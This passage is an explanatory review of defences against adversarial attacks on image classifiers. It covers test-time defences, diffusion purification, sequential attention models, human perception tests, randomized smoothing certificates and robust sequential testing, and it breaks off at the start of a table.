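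|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 2× | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Purifies the input in a single step | 4× | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Raises confidence in the first answer | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Makes the input look clean to an attack detector | 40× | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Lowers confidence in the first answer | 46× | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Corrects the activity of each layer | 59× | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
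| Adds noise to the input and removes it | 176× | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| Restores natural structure, using other images | 407× | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Makes the answers for altered copies agree | 518× | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

The limit on pixel changes was 8/255, except for the defence that corrects each layer, where it was 2/255. Croce and colleagues got the 34.5% for that defence when they repeated the original test. The defence's designers had claimed 50%.

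Every reported figure was too high, and four defences left the network weaker than it was without them. For three of those four the loss was only one or two points, so the safest reading is that they had no effect. Croce and colleagues also had to run the defence that needs 407 times the computation on batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened it. Still, a defence that has no effect is not worth using if it needs 46 or 407 times the computation.

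Taking more time did not make the defences more robust. The slowest defence kept 3.7% accuracy, while ordinary robustly trained networks in the table kept around 60% and need only a single pass. The only large gain came from adding and removing noise, which raised accuracy from 0% to 33.7%.

Extra steps can be useless, as they are in the defence that adjusts the image to raise the network's confidence in its first answer. If the attacker has made that answer wrong, the defence strengthens the wrong answer. It looked robust because very high confidence flattens the loss and leaves PGD with almost no gradient. When Croce and colleagues switched to a black-box attack that uses only the predicted labels, the defended and undefended networks both scored 66.6%.

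Several of the original tests had a simpler flaw. The designers ran AutoAttack on the undefended network and then fed the resulting images to the defence. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original by default, so many of the "attacked" images were clean. Correcting this and using a stronger attack lowered the differential-equation defence's accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2%.

The nine defences date from 2020 to 2022. Later designs may do better, but the defended network in *DRIFT* (2025) still failed under an adaptive attack.

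A defence can also adapt a trained network without slowing its answers. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, use the training data to find the internal features that small input changes disturb least, then restrict the network's last layer to those features. They do this once, before the network goes into use. They report consistent gains under adaptive attacks, though these results come from their own tests.

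### Purification by diffusion

The defence that adds and removes noise is an early relative of diffusion purification. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images in small steps, and people mostly use it to generate pictures from pure noise. Blau, Ganz and colleagues (2022), in *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models*, use one to clean an attacked image. They first mix the image with random noise:

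noisy image = √a · image + √(1 − a) · noise

Here a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller a means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, adding a little fresh noise after most steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation, while the model fills in lost detail using what it has learned about natural images.

Adding too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while adding too much can make the model generate a picture from another class. Generating a picture from pure noise takes about 1,000 passes through the denoising network. Blau and colleagues start at level 140 and go down in steps of 10, so they need only about 15 passes before the classifier can begin. Each pass works on the output of the last, so extra hardware cannot shorten the wait by running them in parallel, as it can with independent dropout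 passes. In their own evaluation on CIFAR-10, Blau and colleagues report better results than leading defences.

An attacker's perturbation can still affect a classifier when the added noise is much larger. Suppose a = 0.8 and the attacker changes each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03. After mixing, the change to each number is about 0.027 and the noise is typically 0.45, roughly 17 times as large. But the attacker's changes add up while the noise mostly cancels, as Goodfellow and colleagues describe. In a simple classifier with equal weights, the attacker's changes shift the total by about 82, while the noise typically shifts it by 25. Averaging over many draws removes the noise from the total but leaves the attacker's shift of 82.

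Any real protection must therefore come from the denoising network, which may treat the perturbation as unnatural and remove it. The 33.7% for the older defence suggests that denoising gives some protection. That defence adds noise only at the start, whereas Blau and colleagues add more along the way and expect this to help even against attackers who know the method. Fresh noise at every step makes a single gradient less reliable, but only an attack with enough draws can test whether it also makes the average answer harder to move.

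### Does a slow defence also slow the attacker?

A strong attack on a slow classifier can be practical, though defenders sometimes argue that it would take too long. Athalye and colleagues broke a random-resizing defence by averaging over draws from a larger set of random choices, an attack its designers had called "computationally impossible". Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

For each answer, the noise-removing defence in the table makes 10 noisy copies of the image, purifies each one and averages the classifier's outputs. Croce and colleagues attacked it with 10 steps of 200 draws each. If each draw purifies one copy, the attack processes 2,000 copies, 200 times as many as an answer. Computing a gradient takes about three times as long as a plain forward pass, so the attack takes roughly as much computing time as 600 answers.

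If the unprotected classifier needs 5 milliseconds, a purified answer takes 176 times as long, or 0.9 seconds, and the attack takes about 9 minutes. If the defender doubles the number of denoising steps, the answer takes nearly 2 seconds and the attack 18 minutes. The attack still takes 600 times as long as the answer, but the defender spends the extra time on every input, including the clean ones, and may face a deadline. Someone preparing a sticker for a road sign can let a computer run overnight, spread the draws over many processors, and use the result for months. Athalye and colleagues likewise conclude that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

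The attacker can also avoid much of the computation. Against the differential-equation defence, Croce and colleagues prepared the perturbations on the underlying network without running the slow part. For the defence that lowers confidence in the first answer, they prepared the attack using 5 optimisation steps instead of the defence's usual 20. The perturbations also worked on the full version.

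Delay offers some protection when the attacker has to use the defended system itself. The label-only attack on the confidence-raising defence used 10,000 queries. These would take 50 seconds at 5 milliseconds each but about two and a half hours at 0.9 seconds each, and in that time an operator might notice and block them. An attacker who has to compute a new perturbation for every camera frame would also struggle against a slow classifier. Any claim that delay protects a system assumes a limit on the attacker's time or queries, so the threat model has to include that limit.

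Slow defences are also harder for researchers to test and improve. One version of ME-Net needs about a second of processor time per image, so Tramèr and colleagues tested it only with the attack that had worked best on the faster version. They estimated that adversarial training of the slow version would take on the order of 10 processor-years. The improved attack of Sitawarin and colleagues needs more than 1,000 steps to reach its full effect, while 10 are enough against a network without randomness. Limited computing power restricted them to 50 steps per image in training, which probably explains why adversarial training did so little for their defence on Imagenette. Slow defences are therefore likely to be tested against weaker attacks, which makes their published robust accuracy less reliable than the same figure for a fast defence.

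## Do more looks at the same image make a network harder to fool?

Most of the slow defences that Croce and colleagues re-measured are added to an existing network. The extra steps can also be built into a network that is then trained as a whole on attacked images. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) does this with S3TA, a model that processes the same image several times before classifying it. S3TA doesn't use random numbers or voting, so any gain from the extra steps has to come from further processing.

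### How S3TA looks at an image

A ResNet-152, a standard image network with 152 layers, processes the image once and outputs a 28 × 28 grid. At each position in the grid, 32 numbers form a key that indicates what kind of thing is there, and another 2,016 numbers hold the details. Both come with a fixed code for the location.

A much smaller network, the controller, then reads from this grid step by step. At each step it produces a query, a list of numbers in the same format as the keys. The model compares the query with the key at every position and converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, with the largest weights at the positions that match best. The controller then receives a weighted sum over all 784 positions:

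result = w₁ · details₁ + w₂ · details₂ + … + w₇₈₄ · details₇₈₄

This result changes the controller's internal state, which determines the next query, so information from one part of the image can affect which part the model attends to next. S3TA sends four queries at each step and takes its answer from the controller's state after the last step.

Zoran and colleagues fixed the number of steps in advance at 2, 4, 8 or 16. S3TA has no stopping rule, so it takes as long over an easy image as over a hard one. It also reads the same grid at every look, so if an attack has put traces of a dog into the background of that grid, a further look will pick up the same traces.

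### What each extra step adds

The main test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each photograph, the attacker picked a wrong class at random and tried to make the network output it by changing each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 255. The attack succeeds only if the network outputs the chosen class, so other wrong answers lower accuracy but don't count as successful attacks. All the models in the table went through adversarial training with ten-step PGD.

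| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy, 100 attack steps (%) | Accuracy, 1,000 attack steps (%) | Attack success, 1,000 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 alone | 70.7 | 36.9 | 29.5 | 55.8 |
| S3TA, 2 steps | 72.3 | 40.1 | 34.0 | 50.4 |
| S3TA, 4 steps | 72.5 | 42.5 | 38.0 | 47.5 |
| S3TA, 8 steps | 72.1 | 42.6 | 38.5 | 47.1 |
| S3TA, 16 steps | 72.5 | 44.2 | 38.7 | 48.2 |

Under the longer attack, S3TA with 4 steps is 8.5 points more accurate than the ResNet. Going from 4 to 8 steps adds 0.5 points, and going from 8 to 16 adds 0.2, for a total gain of 9.2 points. The attacker succeeds slightly more often against the 16-step model than against the 8-step model.

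That last difference is probably not meaningful. Zoran and colleagues trained one model for each number of steps, and chance in training could easily produce a difference of one point. The order was reversed when they ran a 10,000-step attack on 2,200 images, which succeeded against 51.9% of images for the 8-step model and 50.2% for the 16-step model. With so few images, each figure has a standard error of about one point. It seems safest to treat the two models as equally robust.

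The 2-step model's 4.5-point gain over the ResNet is also hard to attribute to extra time. The controller sends its first queries before it receives anything from the image, so only the second set can depend on what the first returned. Zoran and colleagues credit the gain to the narrow channel between the image and the answer. Because the model uses weighted sums over large parts of the image, a change in one small area should have less effect. They also changed the ResNet inside S3TA to output a 28 × 28 grid instead of the usual 7 × 7, and the finer grid may explain some of the gain.

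### Is it a "computational race"?

Zoran and colleagues describe their result as a "computational race" in which the defender can answer a stronger attack with more steps. They point out that S3TA with 16 steps is more accurate after 1,000 attack steps than the ResNet is after 100. But these two models also differ in design. Among the S3TA models, the lead of 16 steps over 8 shrinks as the attack gets longer, from 1.6 points at 100 attack steps to 0.5 at 250 and 0.2 at 1,000. The attacker also gains little from going beyond 1,000 steps. More computation soon stops helping either side much, and by then the attacker gets the chosen answer on nearly half of the images.

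Going by the published layer sizes, running the controller for 16 steps adds less than a tenth to the total number of multiplications. Each step takes roughly 50 million, while an ordinary ResNet-152 needs about 11 billion for an image of this size, and the altered version needs more. The delay may grow by more than a tenth, because the steps have to run one after another. Training took between 42 and 70 hours, depending on the number of steps. The extra steps also add little computation for the attacker, since each attack step runs through the same small controller.

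The table also can't show what happens when a trained network takes more steps, because each row is a separately trained model. Zoran and colleagues even trained the 16-step model in stages, using 4 steps for the first 35 passes through the training images, 8 for the next 35, and 16 for the remaining 50.

Training against stronger attacks made far more difference than adding steps to the model. When Zoran and colleagues trained the 16-step model against 30-step PGD attacks instead of 10-step ones, its accuracy under the 1,000-step attack rose from 38.7% to 46.1%, and attack success fell from 48.2% to 24.9%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 72.5% to 64.6%. The extra computation is needed only during training, so the network takes no longer to answer. Part of the advantage comes from the model's design, since a ResNet-152 with the same training reached only 36.2%.

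Zoran and colleagues note that PGD may not be the best attack on a sequential model and that they used it for lack of a better one. They also tried an attack that adjusts its steps with Adam, a standard optimisation method. The 16-step model with the stronger training had an accuracy of 36.8% after 250 steps of this attack, compared with 46.7% after 250 steps of PGD. Switching from PGD to the Adam attack reduced the ResNet's accuracy slightly more, so PGD was the weaker attack on both models.

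The attacker's goal matters even more. With 200 PGD steps and the same limit on pixel changes, an untargeted attack left that 16-step model with 9.8% accuracy and the ResNet with 6.3%. ImageNet contains many similar classes, such as breeds of dog, and an untargeted attacker only needs to push the image into the nearest wrong class. Zoran and colleagues preferred random targets because confusing two breeds is a less meaningful failure. That is reasonable for comparing models, but 46.1% is not the share of images that are safe from attack.

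### Running one trained network for longer

Some networks apply the same layers repeatedly, so researchers can run a single trained network for more or fewer steps. Extra steps can help when images are randomly corrupted rather than altered to mislead the network. In *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025), a recurrent network needed 6 steps to reach 60% accuracy on moderately corrupted photographs and 13 on heavily corrupted ones.

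Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test with attacks in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*. They used RAFT, a network that estimates motion between video frames and refines its estimate step by step. A small added classifier uses RAFT's internal state to predict whether an approaching object will hit or miss the observer. The attacker paints a texture on the object, and its pattern stays the same as the object comes closer.

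Under white-box PGD, RAFT was about equally robust with 1 and 6 steps and substantially more robust with 12. Under black-box attacks, the number of steps made no difference. With fog or a shaking camera, RAFT did worse with 12 steps than with fewer. In versions of RAFT that Garcia-Duran and colleagues retrained on coarser images, extra steps had little or no consistent effect even under white-box attacks.

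Garcia-Duran and colleagues think repeated refinement may make networks more robust to white-box attacks. But a gain that appears only when the attacker uses gradients could mean that the longer computation makes those gradients less useful. Athalye and colleagues found this with other defences. An attack designed for the 12-step version would help to settle whether the network is really harder to fool.

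*Keep It Real* (2025) found that one such gain came mainly from hiding the gradient. Earlier work had claimed that compressing an image several times in a row protects a classifier better than compressing it once. Attacks that calculated gradients through every round did perform badly, but a perturbation prepared against a single round also defeated the version with many rounds.

Equilibrium networks apply one layer repeatedly until the output stops changing. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, showed that testing with ordinary attacks can make these networks look far more robust than they are. One network, which stopped after 8 steps without settling, had 80.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD, higher than its 78.2% on clean images. A black-box attack that only queried the network reduced its accuracy to 6.0%.

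Ordinary PGD uses only the gradient at the final step, so a network that answers from an earlier step looks more robust than it is. Yang and colleagues therefore built attacks that use the gradients at intermediate steps. The table gives the lowest accuracy they found for three adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. Each network could answer from an early step, the last step, or the average of its internal states over all steps.

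| Network | Early step (%) | Last step (%) | Average of all steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with exact gradients | 12.4 | 36.7 | 39.2 |
| Trained with approximate gradients | 25.4 | 37.3 | 47.1 |
| Larger network, approximate gradients | 48.9 | 44.0 | 51.7 |

Running to the end made the two smaller networks much more robust but the larger one less robust. Under ordinary PGD, the first network had looked twice as robust at the early step as at the last one (75.3% against 37.8%), but the better attack reversed the order. Averaging was best in all three cases, presumably because one perturbation then has to work against many different states. But Yang and colleagues cite ordinary networks of similar size with 48.5% and 52.2% under their strongest listed attack, slightly more than the 47.1% and 51.7% in the table. Repeated steps may improve an equilibrium network without giving it any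 advantage over an ordinary single-pass network.

An older feedback network behaved similarly. *Predify* (2021) added connections that let later layers send predictions back to earlier ones, and tested attacks at successive time steps. With more steps, an attacker needed a slightly larger perturbation to fool the network.

Two recent methods use the extra steps to adapt a vision-language model (one that matches images with written descriptions) to each input. In *T-VSS* (2026), accuracy under attack rose from 48.5% with one update step to 51.3% with five, while clean accuracy fell from 52.2% to 51.4%. In *TAME* (2026), a single update raised accuracy under 100-step PGD by 15 to 26 points on average and added 0.1 to 0.17 seconds per image. Further updates helped on some image collections and had almost no effect on others. So the first step brings most of the benefit here too. As with earlier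 defences of this type, how much of that benefit is real depends on whether the attacker accounts for the updates.

### People who see an attacked image briefly

Zoran and colleagues took inspiration from human vision, which uses feedback connections and repeated eye movements. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether people make the same mistakes as networks when they have little time to use feedback or move their eyes. They showed photographs to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then covered each image with a rapid series of random patterns. The participants had over two seconds to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

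Elsayed and colleagues prepared the perturbations using ten networks, each with a filter in front that imitates the blurring in the human eye. The changes were visible, at 32 on a scale of 255. To check that people weren't just struggling with a worse image, they also tested photographs with the perturbation added upside down, which keeps its strength and texture but means it no longer lines up with the picture.

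In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), people made more mistakes with the proper perturbation than with the upside-down one, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The effect is real but small compared with the effect on two networks not used to prepare the images, which the same images fooled between 57% and 89% of the time.

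In another condition, neither answer people could choose was right. For example, they might see an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the attacker's class more often than chance. The bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in slow ones. This may be because further thought helps, or because people answered quickly when the perturbation had worked well on them.

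The experiment did not compare short and long exposures directly. For longer viewing, Elsayed and colleagues relied on their own inspection of the images and an email survey of 13 participants. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat-and-dog test without a time limit on about 50 new participants. The error rate was 13.5% with the proper perturbation and 8.9% with the control, so extra time did not remove the whole difference, though Veerabadran and colleagues caution that the perturbation may have covered important parts of the animals. In a further experiment, people compared two altered versions of a photograph for as long as they liked, with changes of only 2 on the 255 scale. They chose the version that the attack favoured 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. A network that had not been used to prepare the attack chose it 85.3% of the time.

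People who can take their time are much harder to fool with these images than networks are, but the reason is uncertain. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Feedback in the brain may make people more robust, in which case networks could copy it. Or people may still be vulnerable to other perturbations, and the ones prepared on networks without feedback may not transfer to a brain that has had time to use feedback. An attacker can't calculate gradients through a brain, so these experiments tested people only with black-box attacks, while S3TA was tested with white-box ones.

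## How many samples does a provable guarantee need?

Testing a classifier with an attack gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy. A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack can alter the classifier's answer to a given input with a change below a stated size. The usual way to get a certificate for a large network is randomized smoothing. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to many copies of an image, run an ordinary network on each copy, and return the class with the most votes.

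### How far an attack can move the vote

The noise is Gaussian, and σ is its typical size for each number in the image, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues measure an attacker's change by its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With a length of 1, an attacker could change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 on a scale of 255. They proved that the majority class stays the same for every change shorter than

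R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is a lower bound on the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the winning class. The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, 1 for 84.1%, 2 for 97.7% and 3 for 99.87%.

The formula comes from the worst network that could produce the same votes. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, with a spread of σ in every direction, and a share p of the cloud lies in the winning class. In the worst network, a flat boundary separates the winning class from everything else, and the strongest attack moves the image straight towards it. The boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the image. Moving the image a distance d towards it lowers the winning class's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches 50% at the boundary. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the radius R is 0.58, and a change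 of length 0.3 cannot lower the share below 87%.

In the stop-sign example, more readings helped only if the attack left p above 0.5. A certificate proves that this condition holds for every change within the radius. It does not prove that the answer is correct, since a classifier can be wrong about an image and stay wrong under any small change.

Adding noise does not by itself make a classifier robust. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a two-class linear classifier changes none of its answers. A network benefits from smoothing only if it classifies noisy images consistently, so they trained theirs on images with the same kind of noise.

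### What a given number of votes can prove

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the defender has to estimate it from a sample of votes. In the best case, all n votes agree, which happens with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to an allowed error of 0.001 gives a lower bound on p of 0.001^(1/n). Putting this bound into the formula for R gives the largest radius that n samples can certify.

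| Samples, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Largest radius | Radius for σ = 0.25 | Time per CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.5σ | 0.38 | 0.015 s |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.5σ | 0.62 | 0.15 s |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.2σ | 0.80 | 1.5 s |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.8σ | 0.95 | 15 s |

Cohen and colleagues measured the last of these times, using a 110-layer network on a single graphics card. The other times are scaled from it, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of samples. On ImageNet, 100,000 samples took 110 seconds per image. Each tenfold increase in samples adds less to the radius than the one before. A radius of 4σ would need about 218,000 agreeing votes, although Cohen and colleagues give a rough figure of 100,000, which later papers repeat.

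When the votes are divided, the true value of p soon limits the radius, however many samples the defender takes. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, used a statistical model fitted to real networks to compare two ways of increasing computation 50-fold. Taking 50 times as many samples from one network increased the expected radius by 28%. Averaging the outputs of 50 networks for each noisy copy increased it by 191%, because the combined network classifies noisy copies more consistently, which raises p.

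### Answering takes far fewer samples than certifying

A smoothed classifier can answer without calculating a radius, because it only has to establish which class would win with unlimited samples. Cohen and colleagues test whether the leading class's margin over the runner-up could be due to chance, and the classifier abstains if it could. With 100 samples and an allowed error of 0.001, a class needs at least 67 votes to be chosen if only two classes receive any.

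On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the classifier took 0.15 seconds to answer from 100 samples, and 65% of its answers were right. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause many more abstentions with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius, which make the vote nearly even.

Engineers can often do the certification before the system goes into use. They certify a set of test images and report certified accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. They can spend hours on this, and the deployed classifier then needs only enough samples to classify each image. But certified accuracy describes the whole test set, so it does not show whether the answer for a new image is safe.

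Certifying each image as it arrives can show that an attack of limited size did not change the classifier's answer. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker changed it by less than 0.5, the original image also lies within that radius and gets the same answer. Neither high confidence nor a short response time can establish this. However, certification adds to the response time, which matters for a system with a deadline.

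### Stopping as soon as the votes settle the question

A user who wants to certify each image usually needs only a yes or no for a radius chosen in advance, and for many images this takes fewer than 100,000 samples. Horváth and colleagues first pick the leading class from a separate set of votes, then test it in stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 fresh samples. After each stage, the procedure certifies the image, stops without certifying it, or continues to the next stage.

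Suppose the chosen radius equals σ, so the winning class needs a true share of at least 84.1%. With their settings, 96 or more votes out of the first 100 certify the image, 70 or fewer end the attempt, and any number in between leads to the second stage.

Each of the four looks at the data could, by chance, produce a false certificate. To keep the total risk at 0.1%, Horváth and colleagues allow each look a quarter of that risk, a standard adjustment called the Bonferroni correction. Each look must then meet a stricter standard, so they compensate by using 120,000 samples in the last stage instead of 100,000.

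On CIFAR-10, with the radius equal to σ, 75% of attempts ended in the first stage and only 3% reached the last. The average number of samples was 20 times lower than the fixed 100,000, and 34 times lower for a network trained to classify noisy copies more consistently. In the first case, the few attempts that reached the last stage used about four fifths of all the samples, so some waits were much longer than the average.

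The reduction in samples is smaller for larger radii. A radius of 3σ requires a true share of 99.87%, which even 1,000 agreeing votes are not enough to prove, and Horváth and colleagues needed only 5 to 6 times fewer samples than the fixed procedure. Their largest reduction, 55-fold, was for an ensemble of ten networks and a small radius.

With fixed stages, the classifier must finish the second stage even if an image needs only 150 samples. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) avoids this with a confidence sequence, which gives new upper and lower bounds on the vote share after every sample. The chance that any of these bounds is wrong stays below the allowed error, so the classifier can stop at any time without weakening the guarantee.

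One way to construct such a sequence uses imaginary bets. For each possible value of the vote share, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every vote, at odds that would be fair if that value were true. In a fair game, the chance of reaching 1,000 units is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the gambler plays. The procedure therefore rules out a value as soon as the gambler betting against it has 1,000 units. The gambler divides each bet according to the votes so far, and this works well even when the true share is unknown. Wald's sequential probability ratio test would need the fewest samples, but only if the true share were known.

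If every vote agrees, this method certifies a radius of σ after 55 samples. A test with a sample size fixed in advance could do it with 40, so being able to stop at any time requires 15 more samples in this case. The staged procedure needs 100.

Voráček compared the two sequential methods on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and then repeated the experiment with a retrained network. The table gives the average number of samples per image.

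| Radius | Staged, first network | Any-time, first network | Staged, retrained network | Any-time, retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 | 4,150 | 2,206 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 | 2,266 | 1,665 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,130 | 4,760 | 3,932 |

The any-time method always needed fewer samples, but the saving ranged from almost three quarters to less than a fifth. The saving probably depends on how many images have a vote share close to the required one, since these take longest to settle. On the first network, the average time per image fell from 0.13–0.30 seconds to 0.05–0.17 seconds. At the same speed, 100,000 samples would take more than 6 seconds.

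### Certifying with a single pass

The number of samples used in practice is still typically in the tens or hundreds of thousands, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). Several recent methods replace most of the sampling with a calculation that takes less compute, but this changes the basis for the certificate.

Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), in *Accelerated Smoothing*, train a second network to predict how the votes would divide. Their method needs one pass through this network per image, plus 100 ordinary samples to check the winning class, and they report that it makes certification nearly 600 times faster. It then calculates the radius as if the predicted votes were real. They acknowledge that the second network can overestimate the radius, so the result is an estimate and not a proof. Collecting the votes to train that network took more than 180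 hours.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the network once and calculate how noise would spread its outputs if the network behaved linearly around the image. They then sample from the resulting distribution, which requires no further passes through the network. They report that this is nearly ten times faster on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

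Lin and colleagues argue theoretically that their certificates are valid. However, their statistical bound covers only the error from drawing a limited number of samples, and the distribution they draw from is itself an approximation. The linear calculation assumes small noise, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 14 on a CIFAR-10 image, many times the radius it could certify. Until others have tested the approximation, their speed-up is not directly comparable with Voráček's, which keeps the original guarantee.

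In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski accept a weaker guarantee. They use a test that takes little compute, such as whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold, and they set the threshold using typical clean images. In their ImageNet experiment, the guarantee is that on average at most 5% of future inputs will pass the test even though an attack has changed the answer.

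The 51-pass test certified 56% of images at a radius of 0.14, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing, which needed 2,000 passes. Choosing the class took 50 of the 51 passes. When Zargarbashi and colleagues used full certification for the images that failed the 51-pass test, the share certified rose to 72%, with an average of 829 passes.

The 5% limit holds against the worst permitted change to each image, but only as an average over images. The failures could all fall on one class, such as stop signs, and an attacker who can choose which images to attack could concentrate on that class. An average guarantee suits a service that handles many inputs of similar importance better than one where a single error is dangerous.

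A different approach is to prove a larger radius from the same votes. Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius cannot be improved using the votes alone. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses a limit on how quickly the network's outputs can change near the image.

### Limits of the guarantee

The certificate covers only changes up to a certain length, and the changes in realistic attacks can be much longer. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value by half its range has a length of about 17. Rotating a sign slightly can also change many pixels by a large amount. Voráček notes that researchers have adapted smoothing to other kinds of change, including patches, but each version needs its own noise and proof. Horváth and colleagues warn that someone could use certificates like theirs to persuade regulators that a system is safe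 against real-world threats in general.

Most of the attacks on CIFAR-10 could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, which allows a total change of length up to 1.74. The best ensemble that Horváth and colleagues tested at σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 25.0% at a radius of 1.75, so no attack within the 8/255 limit can reduce its accuracy much below that. Its clean accuracy was only 52.4%. Adversarially trained networks keep around 60% accuracy under the strongest known attacks at that limit, but that figure is not proven. ImageNet images have far more pixels, so the same limit allows changes of length up to about 12.

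More noise makes larger radii possible but also hides details that the network needs. Cohen and colleagues report the following results on ImageNet.

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy (%) | Radius | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 0.5 | 49 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 1.0 | 37 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 3.0 | 12 |

More samples cannot recover this lost accuracy, because it comes from what the network can recognise in noisy images.

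The proof also assumes that the noise is Gaussian. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, changed at most one bit in every 64 from a widely used random-number generator so that the noise was never negative. Among the CIFAR-10 images that kept the same predicted class, 28% received a certified radius more than 1.5 times as large as before, and the largest increase was 81-fold. One-sided noise varies less than the formula assumes, which probably explains why more of the copies agreed.

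If the certified radius is overstated, attacks can succeed at distances the certificate rules out. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they succeeded on 17% of images at 1.5 times the certified radius and on 53% at twice the radius. The altered generator passed NIST's standard tests of randomness, so Dahiya and colleagues want those tests updated for machine learning. Their attacker needs access to the software or to the service that supplies the noise. An attacker with that access might be able to alter the classifier directly, but users would be more likely to notice that than the biased noise, which barely changed the classifier's accuracy.

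## Does it help to wait for new observations?

Noisy copies of an altered image all contain the alteration, but a classifier that processes a signal from a microphone or other sensor receives new data at each step. To control its answer, an attacker has to alter the signal for as long as the classifier collects data, or alter the few moments that most affect the answer. Otherwise, if the classifier waits for unaltered observations, they can make the average evidence favor the correct answer again.

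How long the classifier has to wait depends mainly on the share of observations the attacker controls. Statisticians worked out the theory long before the first attacks on neural networks.

### Designing for the worst case

Wald's test requires the designer to know how probable each observation is under each class, and an attack makes those probabilities wrong. A robust test therefore gives each class a whole set of possible probability distributions. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, trace this approach to a 1965 paper by the statistician Peter Huber. In Huber's model, most observations follow a known distribution, but a share ε can follow any distribution at all:

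actual distribution = (1 − ε) · known distribution + ε · anything

The designer then looks for the least favourable pair, which is the two distributions, one from each class's set, that are hardest to tell apart. A likelihood-ratio test designed for that pair gives the best protection against the worst case, because no other pair in the sets can produce a higher error. The attacker gains nothing by coordinating the corruption over time, as long as the probability of corruption at each moment, given everything that has happened so far, stays within ε.

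For Huber's model, the test adds up log-likelihood ratios but limits how much each observation can contribute. Suppose a sensor's scores average +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 2. A score of x contributes x/2, so a clean score from the first class contributes 0.5 on average. One forged score of −100 contributes −50 and cancels about 100 clean ones. If the designer limits each contribution to between −1 and +1, the forged score contributes −1 and the average clean contribution falls to about 0.33, so the forgery cancels about three clean scores.

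An attacker who faces this limit does best with forged observations that look ordinary. Fauß and colleagues show in their overview that the most damaging outliers resemble clean data from the other class, so discarding extreme values does not protect against them.

If ε is large enough, the two sets overlap, and the same distribution can come from either class. In one example with two bell-shaped distributions, this happens at about 28% corruption. Beyond that point, no test can do better than guessing in the worst case, however many observations it uses. Classes with less similar clean data can tolerate more corruption, up to a limit of 50%.

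### How the wait grows with the attacker's share

The sign classifier that waits for a lead of k readings is a convenient example because each reading counts as one vote and needs no further limit. Clean readings are correct 80% of the time. With probability ε, the attacker replaces each reading with a vote for the wrong class, which lowers the share of correct votes to 0.8 × (1 − ε). The table shows the lead that keeps errors at or below 1% and the average number of readings needed to reach it.

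| Readings corrupted | Right votes | Lead needed | Mean readings under attack | Mean readings without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
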